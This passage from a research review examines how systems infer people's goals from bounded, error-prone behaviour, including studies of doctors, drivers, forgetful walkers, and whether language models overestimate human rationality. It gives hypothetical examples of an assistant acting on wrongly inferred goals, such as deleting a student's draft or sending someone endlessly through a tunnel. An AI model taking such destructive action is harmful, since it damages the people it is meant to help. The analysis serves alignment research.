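Some programs avoid the ambiguity between planners and goals by fixing the goal in advance. In *Inverse Decision Modeling*, Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) acknowledge that behaviour alone cannot determine both a decision-maker's goal and how they plan, so they let an investigator specify what the decision-maker ought to want and ask how far the behaviour departs from it. In their example, the program estimates three limits: how flexibly someone chooses actions, how optimistic their picture of the world is, and how readily they change their beliefs. It does this by drawing many samples from the values that could explain the behaviour.

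In one simulation, doctors could order another test or give a diagnosis. Each test was right 70% of the time and lost the doctor 1 point, while a correct diagnosis earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 36. The goal-inference program could distinguish between two kinds of doctor who diagnosed too early. One overestimated how much a test result reveals. The other read the results correctly but was reluctant to keep revising a belief, and so settled for less evidence.

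Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, applied to the same doctors, attributed their haste to their values. The true penalty for a wrong diagnosis is 3.6 times the reward for a correct one. The method estimated 2.7 times for the first doctor and 2.6 for the second, as if both cared less about misdiagnosing patients than they did. A good planner model should prevent this mistake, but the limited-planner program avoided it here only because the investigators had supplied the true values.

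Jarrett and colleagues also applied the method to records of 1,737 patients in a study of dementia, where clinicians decided every six months whether to order a brain scan. The clinicians seemed less optimistic about women, people over 75 and carriers of a genetic risk factor, which fits medical knowledge about who is at risk. Optimism on the program's scale was 0.26 for patients overall and below 0.002 for each of these groups. But nobody knows how optimistic the clinicians were, and the researchers chose the rewards, subtracting 1 point per scan and adding 2.5 for reaching 90% certainty. If the clinicians weighed scans differently, the difference could have appeared in the results as optimism or pessimism.

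Two newer programs estimate limits on attention and memory. In Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, a driver pays attention to some objects on the road and plans as if the others did not exist. The probability of attending to a set of objects $C$ is

$$P(C \mid s) \propto \exp\Big(V(s,\pi_C) - |C| + \sum_i \lambda_i\, n_i(C)\Big)$$

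where $V(s,\pi_C)$ is how well the resulting plan really works, $|C|$ is the number of objects, and $n_i(C)$ is the number of objects of type $i$. The first two terms are a calculation of costs and benefits, as in resource rationality. The weights $\lambda_i$ are habits, such as ignoring ice after years of driving in southern California, and the program fits these to the driver's behaviour.

For 1,000 simulated drivers on a small grid, the program recovered the weights for ice and traffic cones well. It did worse for parked cars, because the penalty for hitting one is so large that drivers attend to parked cars whatever their habits. Banerjee and colleagues then simulated 215 drivers in ten traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, the self-driving car company. Each driver attended to one other vehicle at a time, and the program recovered three habits from the equivalent of 12 minutes of driving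 per driver. The surrounding traffic followed recorded movements, but no human drove the car under study.

They also tested whether inverse reinforcement learning could explain a driver who overlooks ice. The method could add rewards for driving on ice and adjust the driver's error rate and patience. The best-fitting model still moved more erratically than the original driver, sometimes failed to reach the destination, and mostly visited only one of two ice patches that the original driver crossed equally often. A less restricted reward function might have fitted better, since a greedy planner paired with a suitable reward function can reproduce any policy. Still, the failure shows that a wrong planner model can sometimes be detected by its poor fit.

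*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models forgetting. A simulated person looks into a room to see an object, then walks down a corridor and turns towards a matching object at the end. At every step, each memory of the object has a probability $\theta$ of vanishing. Zhu and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of 11 values of $\theta$, so that every simulated person did as well as they could with the memory they had.

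The results look like familiar human behaviour. With $\theta = 0.4$, the person learns to stay in the room and look several times. A single memory has a 22% chance of surviving three steps, but if they look on three successive steps, the chance that at least one memory survives the next three steps rises to 37%. With $\theta = 0.7$, people go back to check. With $\theta = 1$, they don't look at all and guess which way to turn.

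To estimate $\theta$, the observer keeps a set of possible values and, for each one, a set of guesses about what the person still remembers. After each move, it gives more weight to the values whose guesses made that move probable. After 100 steps, its average error was 0.0087 on a scale from 0 to 1. The observer was given the maze, the goal and the way memories decay, and the true $\theta$ was always one of the 11 values it considered. Zhu and colleagues did not compare the method with any other or test it on people.

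They did show how such an estimate can be used, by training an assistant that could do nothing, remind the person of the object for a small penalty, or tell them which way to go for a larger one. It learned to leave people with good memories alone, remind moderately forgetful people, and give directions to people who would immediately forget a reminder.

### The missing range of environments

| System | Source of the limits | Whose behaviour | What the test measured |
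|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues | Written by hand, with strengths inferred | Invented characters | Agreement with people about goals |
| Zhi-Xuan and colleagues | Written by hand | Simulated players and five people | Recovery of goals |
| Rane and colleagues | Written by hand, with presence inferred | Simulated walkers | Recovery of goals and agreement with people |
| Jacob and colleagues | Fitted | Simulated walkers, people playing games | Prediction of actions, and in the colour game recovery of what the speaker meant |
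| Jarrett and colleagues | Fitted, within a form written by hand | Simulated doctors and real clinicians | Recovery of limits, for the simulated doctors only |
| Banerjee and colleagues | Fitted habits added to a cost-benefit rule | Simulated drivers | Recovery of limits |
| Zhu and colleagues | Fitted rate of forgetting, within a form written by hand | Simulated walkers | Recovery of limits |

The programs for doctors, drivers and forgetful walkers come closest to bounded optimality, because they compute the best actions for someone with given limits. But they compute these for the same task in which they observe the person. The evolutionary proposal needs a planner that did best over many other situations, and would apply it to a commute without refitting. Finding such a planner would take much more computation. Zhu and colleagues needed 11 trained policies for one small maze with one kind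 of limit.

There is also little human evidence on the most important question, whether a program can recover the known intentions of real people. Only the study with five players and the colour game study tested this. Modelling limited thought barely improved the results in the colour game, and the study with five players did not compare its program with an alternative.

### Whether language models overestimate human rationality

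A designer might skip the planner and ask a language model what someone wants, since such models have learned a great deal about people from text. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) compared several models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-3-8B, with a large dataset of human decisions. When the models simulated or predicted people's choices, their answers were closer to expected value theory than the actual choices were. Under that theory, people multiply each payoff by its probability and pick the option with the highest total. They would take an even chance of $100 over a certain $45, though many people prefer the certain money.

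Liu and colleagues then used another dataset to compare what language models and people infer about a person from their decisions. Their inferences were highly correlated, because people also tend to assume that others choose rationally. The models had learned how people expect others to behave, which differs from how people actually behave.

The models in that study are now far behind the best ones, and there is little direct evidence about their successors. *AI models like ChatGPT and Claude overestimate how smart humans really are*, a news report by Priyadarshini, describes a study that found the same tendency in strategic situations, where each person's best choice depends on what others do. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models have human biases themselves. Larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences, but often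 gave rational answers to questions about beliefs. We can't infer what a model assumes about people from its own biases, however, because a model that reasons correctly could still predict that most people won't.

*Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) combines a language model with inverse planning. The language model turns a description and pictures of a scene into a formal model, and an extended version of the program by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues infers the person's goals and beliefs. This version assumes that people are Boltzmann-rational. The combined system generally matched human judgements better than GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and OpenAI's o3 did when asked directly. Ying and colleagues used human judgements as the standard because they think such questions have no true answer to check against.

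Liu and colleagues' findings cast doubt on agreement with human judges as a standard for goal inference. If human judges overestimate how rationally others choose, a program can closely match their judgments by making the same mistake. The colour game avoids this problem because the correct answer is the patch the speaker was told to describe.

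## Checking the inferred goals when the planner model is wrong

Nobody plans exactly as a model assumes, so a designer needs to know whether a slightly wrong planner model makes the inferred goals slightly wrong or completely wrong.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, loses sleep over it and still finishes late. The student misjudged how long the work would take. A system that assumes people overvalue immediate rewards might instead infer that the student enjoys writing at night. It might then delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

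### How far a small error can spread

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) ask whether the error in the inferred goals stays in proportion to the error in the model. They represent a reward function as a list of numbers, $\theta$, and infer the $\theta$ that makes the observed actions most probable. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the model gives every action the right probability and grows as the model's probabilities get further from the right ones.

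In the worst case, a small error in the planner model can cause a large error in the inferred goals. Suppose someone picks a number between 0 and 1, preferring low numbers if $\theta$ is near 0 and high ones if it is near 1. The system assumes that they are Boltzmann-rational, which is true except that when $\theta$ is below 0.001, they very strongly prefer numbers extremely close to 1. This range is so narrow that the exception hardly changes their overall behaviour. But if the system sees only one choice, and it is 1, it will infer that they want high numbers when they want low ones. Hong and colleagues prove that a person like this exists for any set of observed actions, as long as the actions vary continuously. They consider such people unlikely in practice, because the unusual preference has to fall exactly on the actions that the system happens to see.

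Under an extra condition, the error does stay in proportion:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi)\big]$$

Here $\tilde\theta$ is the inferred reward, $\theta^*$ is the true reward, $\pi^*$ is how the person behaves, and $\tilde\pi$ is how the model predicts someone with the true reward would behave. The condition requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards at a rate of at least $c$ as the reward parameters change. Roughly, if raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action more attractive.

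Suppose the driver has no preference between her two roads, but a slight habit leads her to take the river road on 57% of evenings. A Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$ predicts 50% for a driver with no preference, so fitting it to her choices gives the river road a value 0.28 higher than the other road's. If the roads can differ by at most 2 units either way, the formula limits the error to about 0.48, so this small fault in the model does little harm.

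The condition can fail even in simple tasks, such as Hong and colleagues' grid of nine squares, where moving up is best when a certain reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. It also fails wherever behaviour doesn't depend on the goal, as with a driver who always repeats her last route. Under the evolutionary proposal, we should expect many planners like this, so the guarantee doesn't cover some of the cases most important to the proposal.

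Hong and colleagues found no sudden failures in their experiments. When they simulated people who underestimated the role of chance or overvalued nearby rewards, the error in the inferred reward grew gradually with the bias. They then recorded ten people playing a game of steering a spacecraft to a landing pad. The players often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players and built a series of models that mixed this imitation with a nearly perfect player. The system inferred where the players were trying to land more accurately when the model contained more of the imitation.

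This is encouraging, but each experiment inferred only one number, and mixing in more of the true behaviour is the easiest way for a model to improve. Progress may be less steady when a psychologist corrects a model's account of memory but leaves its account of habit wrong.

### Which wrong models still recover the right goals

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly which errors in the planner model are harmless when the system has unlimited data. An inferred reward function is good enough by their weaker standard if it has the same best policies as the true one, and by their stronger standard if it ranks all policies in the same order.

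A system that assumes people are Boltzmann-rational meets the weaker standard if, in every situation, the person takes the best actions more often than any others and sometimes takes each of the rest. It doesn't matter how their mistakes are spread over the other actions. The system meets the stronger standard only if the person really is Boltzmann-rational, though it may have the wrong value of $\beta$. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a wrong $\beta$ only rescales the rewards. If the person's $\beta$ is half what the system assumes, the inferred rewards are half as large as the true ones. A system that assumes perfect choice tolerates no error by either standard.

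Random errors don't prevent us from inferring a driver's goal if she still takes the best road on six evenings out of ten. The inference goes wrong if she looks only two steps ahead and overlooks the same traffic jam every evening, because her most frequent choice is then the wrong one. Limits on thinking tend to produce this kind of consistent mistake.

The system also needs the right *discount rate*, the share of its value that a reward loses with each step of delay. Suppose the system assumes 1% when the person's rate is 2%, and a reward function gives 990 for entering a tunnel and takes away 1,000 one step later. At 1%, the later loss is worth 990 on entry, so the two amounts cancel. They don't change the behaviour the system predicts, so it can't rule them out. At 2%, the loss is worth only 980, so each trip gains 10. A helper that used this reward function with the person's own rate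 would send them through the tunnel repeatedly. Large enough amounts produce the same gain however close the two rates are.

A later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), measures how far apart two reward functions are on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. If the system is even slightly wrong about the discount rate or about what the person's actions lead to, no standard model can guarantee a distance below 0.5.

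Skalse and Abate also prove that no continuous model, including the Boltzmann model, can guarantee a small distance between the inferred and true rewards when the observed behaviour differs slightly from what the model predicts. Someone who barely prefers the river and someone who barely prefers the highway both choose almost at random, so they behave nearly alike even though they rank the roads in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring the distance between the reward numbers, which would be tiny here. In this example, though, the mistake would matter little to the driver, who hardly cares which road she takes, so it is less serious than the tunnel problem.

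These results are about guarantees that hold for every possible reward function, but few people want anything like the tunnel, and a prior on goals can make such reward functions improbable. In their first paper, Skalse and Abate note that if the true goal almost certainly belongs to some restricted set, the model only needs to tolerate errors within that set. For example, if someone cares only about a single event, the discount rate doesn't affect which policy is best. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan in which wrong models led to large errors that shrank as the models improved.

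The theorems on wrong discount rates assume that people discount exponentially. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) considers other discount curves, including the hyperbolic one. In its example, buying a gym membership has a reward of $-1$, exercising one step later has a reward of $-16$, and the benefit a step after that has a reward of $30$. If a reward $t$ steps away counts for $1/(1+t)$ of its value, the plan is worth $-1 - 16/2 + 30/3 = 1$ at the start. Once the person has paid, exercising is worth $-16 + 30/2 = -1$, and they would rather go home. A naive planner buys the membership and doesn't use it, while a sophisticated one never buys it.

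Skalse and Abate prove that even a perfectly accurate model of such a planner leaves the person's goals too uncertain. In almost any task of limited length, some other reward function would produce the same behavior but have different best policies for someone who discounts exponentially. The same is true of a planner that counts all rewards within a fixed number of steps equally and ignores later ones. So a helper with more foresight could know exactly how far someone looks ahead and still not know what to do for them. They leave open what happens when the system assumes the wrong discount curve.

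### Overestimating how rational someone is

A wrong value of $\beta$ is harmless with unlimited data from a Boltzmann-rational person, but it can badly distort the inferred goals when there are only a few observations. If the driver wants to get home early and takes the slow road by mistake, losing 2 units, that evening favours the wrong goal by a factor of $e^{2\beta}$. The factor is 2.7 if the system assumes $\beta$ is 0.5, and 55 if it assumes 2.

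Underestimating $\beta$ is safer than overestimating it. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* proves that if someone never makes a mistake, their true reward function fits the data as well as any other, whatever $\beta$ the system assumes. A low $\beta$ only makes the system slower to reach a confident conclusion. In the paper's simulations, overestimates were clearly more harmful than underestimates, and the researchers recommend erring on the low side.

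The researchers estimated $\beta$ by giving people a known goal and watching how well they pursued it. Seven people each pursued five goals in a grid where the controls sometimes slipped. For each goal, they gave five demonstrations and chose between two paths five times. The researchers fitted $\beta$ on four of the goals and inferred the fifth. The fitted $\beta$ gave better inferences than $\beta = 1$ from the demonstrations, which the slippery controls made difficult, but no better from the path choices, where people rarely erred.

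### Learning the planner from data

A system could also learn how people plan instead of assuming it. Shah and colleagues used a neural network whose structure imitates a planning calculation. Training can adjust the network to match someone whose goals are known, or hold the network fixed and adjust the goals until they explain the behaviour. They compared two algorithms:

1. *Some goals are known.* Train the network on a person's behaviour in 7,000 mazes with known rewards. Then hold it fixed and infer the rewards in 1,000 other mazes.
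2. *No goals are known.* Train the network to imitate a perfect planner in 7,000 simulated mazes. Then adjust the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour in 8,000 mazes.

Both algorithms assume that a person plans the same way in every maze. Of the six simulated people, one planned perfectly, one was short-sighted, one was a naive hyperbolic discounter, one was a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, and the other two were overconfident and underconfident, respectively, about where their moves would lead. Each also had a version that made random errors. The table shows what share of the greatest possible reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred goals.

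| Method | All simulated people | Perfect planner | Naive discounter | Sophisticated discounter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes perfect planning | 67.0% | 87.3% | 86.4% | 87.5% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann errors | 79.7% | 73.9% | 74.4% | 77.1% |
| Learned planner, some goals known | 89.5% | 86.9% | 91.1% | 91.8% |
| Learned planner, no goals known | 86.4% | 88.5% | 87.5% | 87.9% |
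| Exact planning calculation, not learned | 71.9% | 98.1% | 96.1% | 96.7% |

Learning the planner was better on average than assuming the wrong one. But the network planned only approximately, and Shah and colleagues conclude that approximate planning loses more than learning the planner gains. The last three columns support this conclusion. The first column is less clear, because the exact calculation averaged only 71.9% and must have done badly with some of the other simulated people.

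The second algorithm depends on its first step, imitating a perfect planner. When Shah and colleagues skipped that step, the inferred goals scored 2.6% on average. They had expected trouble, because without it nothing rules out the opposite planner with the opposite rewards. The assumption that people are close to optimal takes the place of a planner prior here.

No real person will supply behaviour from thousands of mazes, and people do not plan the same way in every situation. In the gem puzzles described earlier, people looked further ahead when the puzzle required it. Shah and colleagues suggest a compromise between learning everything and assuming a particular bias. A planner prior is one such compromise, provided that the designer tests the results.

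### Recovering goals that are already known

The easiest test uses simulated people, because the designer gives them their goals and can compare the inferred goals with the real ones. The designer should score the system as Shah and colleagues did, by how well a simulated person would fare if a helper pursued the inferred goals. A score based on the distance between the inferred and true reward values can look good even when the inferred rewards rank outcomes in the wrong order.

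The simulated people should include some who plan in ways that are improbable under the model, such as a driver with a much stronger habit or one with false beliefs about the roads. Otherwise the test shows only that the calculation works when its assumptions are true. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' program, for instance, lost about half its accuracy in a word puzzle when the simulated players searched more crudely than the players in its model.

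If a system passes, researchers can test it on real people whom they ask to pursue a given goal, as in the study with seven participants. These tests are limited because people may plan differently for points than for things they care about, and simulations can't remove that limit.

### Predicting behaviour in new situations

Next, the designer can hold the inferred planner and goals fixed, change the situation, and predict what the person will do. Shah and colleagues kept the rewards in their mazes the same and moved the walls. They point out that several moves are often equally good, so even a correct model may mispredict many moves.

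Some situations make much better tests than others. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* scores a situation $\xi$ by how much it should reduce uncertainty about a person's limits, $\theta$:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(\xi) = H(\theta) - \mathbb{E}_{D \mid \xi}\big[H(\theta \mid D, \xi)\big]$$

$H$ measures uncertainty and $D$ is the behaviour the situation might produce. This was applied to a branching version of the task in which people click to reveal gains and losses before choosing a path. The simulated planners looked one, two or three steps ahead and remembered the last two or five values they had seen.

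In the smallest tree, two levels deep, the planners behaved so similarly that the observer could only guess. In a tree with five levels, it identified both the planning depth and the memory size 88% of the time, compared with 17% by chance. Smaller trees, however, usually gave more information per click, and some simple planners were easiest to recognise in the smallest one. A neural network trained to do the scoring faster ranked the trees correctly, but so did the simple rule of choosing the largest. In the five-level tree, the network identified both limits only 46% of the time.

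These simulated planners had known goals, so the experiment measured how well a situation reveals their limits. A test of inferred goals may need a different situation. The visitor at the fair, who took the mug by the gate and later chose the lamp when both prizes were in view, shows why. With the probabilities from that example, his choice at the gate should give 0.13 bits of information about how he plans but only 0.06 about which prize he prefers. (One bit settles a question with two equally likely answers.) His choice at the table gives 0.53 bits about his preference and none about his planning, so a designer who wants to check both planning and preference should use both situations.

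Accurate predictions don't show that the inferred goals are right. If one planner-reward pair predicts every choice in every new situation, so does the pair with both planner and reward reversed, and a helper that pursued the reversed reward would do the worst thing possible. The inferred goals can also be wrong in less extreme ways. In one simulation in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, a Boltzmann model fitted the behaviour of a very short-sighted person almost perfectly, but it could do so with nearly any reward function. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that a wrong model of behaviour still yields a definite reward function, which may not be the person's own. Similarly, Banerjee and colleagues point out that even if a model wrongly assumes that people notice everything, some sensible reward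 function may still capture their behaviour well enough.

### Changing the assumed limits

A designer can also rerun the inference with different planning limits and see whether the inferred goals change. The table shows the results for the visitor at different prior probabilities that he plans short-sightedly.

| Prior probability of short-sighted planning | Probability that he prefers the lamp, after he takes the mug | The same, after he also takes the lamp in plain view |
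|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 64% |
| 70% | 42% | 87% |
| 90% | 48% | 89% |

After both choices, the lamp is the more likely preference in every row. A helper could reasonably offer him the lamp, but should be less confident than any single row suggests. The first choice alone supports anything from a strong preference for the mug to almost none.

Changing the assumed computational budget can change the conclusion. The forager in the earlier example looks two steps ahead and finds food because it wants food. If it wanted offspring, which arrive too late for it to foresee, it would find the food only one time in nine. An observer who knows its budget and sees it find food three times in a row has evidence of 729 to 1 that it wants food rather than offspring. An observer who assumes that it looks seven steps ahead learns nothing about which it wants, because at that depth both goals lead to the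 food.

The same test shows when behavior reveals only the ratio between a goal's importance and the penalty for thinking. If the driver always looks two steps ahead, doubling the assumed penalty doubles the inferred importance of getting home. The designer must then measure the penalty another way or avoid decisions that depend on it. The test should also include small changes to the discount rate. If moving it from 1% to 2% makes the system recommend endless trips through a tunnel, the prior on goals is too permissive.

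### Asking people what they regret

Even after these checks, the visitor's choices fit a dislike of long searches as well as they fit short-sightedness. Changing the assumed planning limits only changes how the system divides its probability between the two explanations. To distinguish them, someone could tell him where the lamp was and ask whether he wishes he had looked for it. If he does, his first choice was probably a failure of planning. If he says it wasn't worth the walk, the choice reflected what he wanted.

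To check whether the system has identified people's mistakes, the designer should first record which choices it classifies as mistakes and which as deliberate, then ask people whether they regret them. The designer must keep the answers out of the inference for them to count as a check. If people regret both kinds of choice equally often, the system has not found their mistakes.

The wording of the question matters because people also regret good decisions that turn out badly. A driver who takes the highway on the one evening in a hundred when it jams will wish she hadn't, even if it was the right choice. A better question is whether she would choose differently with the same information and more time to think. Even then, her answer is evidence about her goals only if we assume that people usually mean what they say about their mistakes, which is a normative assumption.

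With that assumption, regret can expose an error that prediction misses, as with the smoker who regrets every cigarette that a model correctly predicts.
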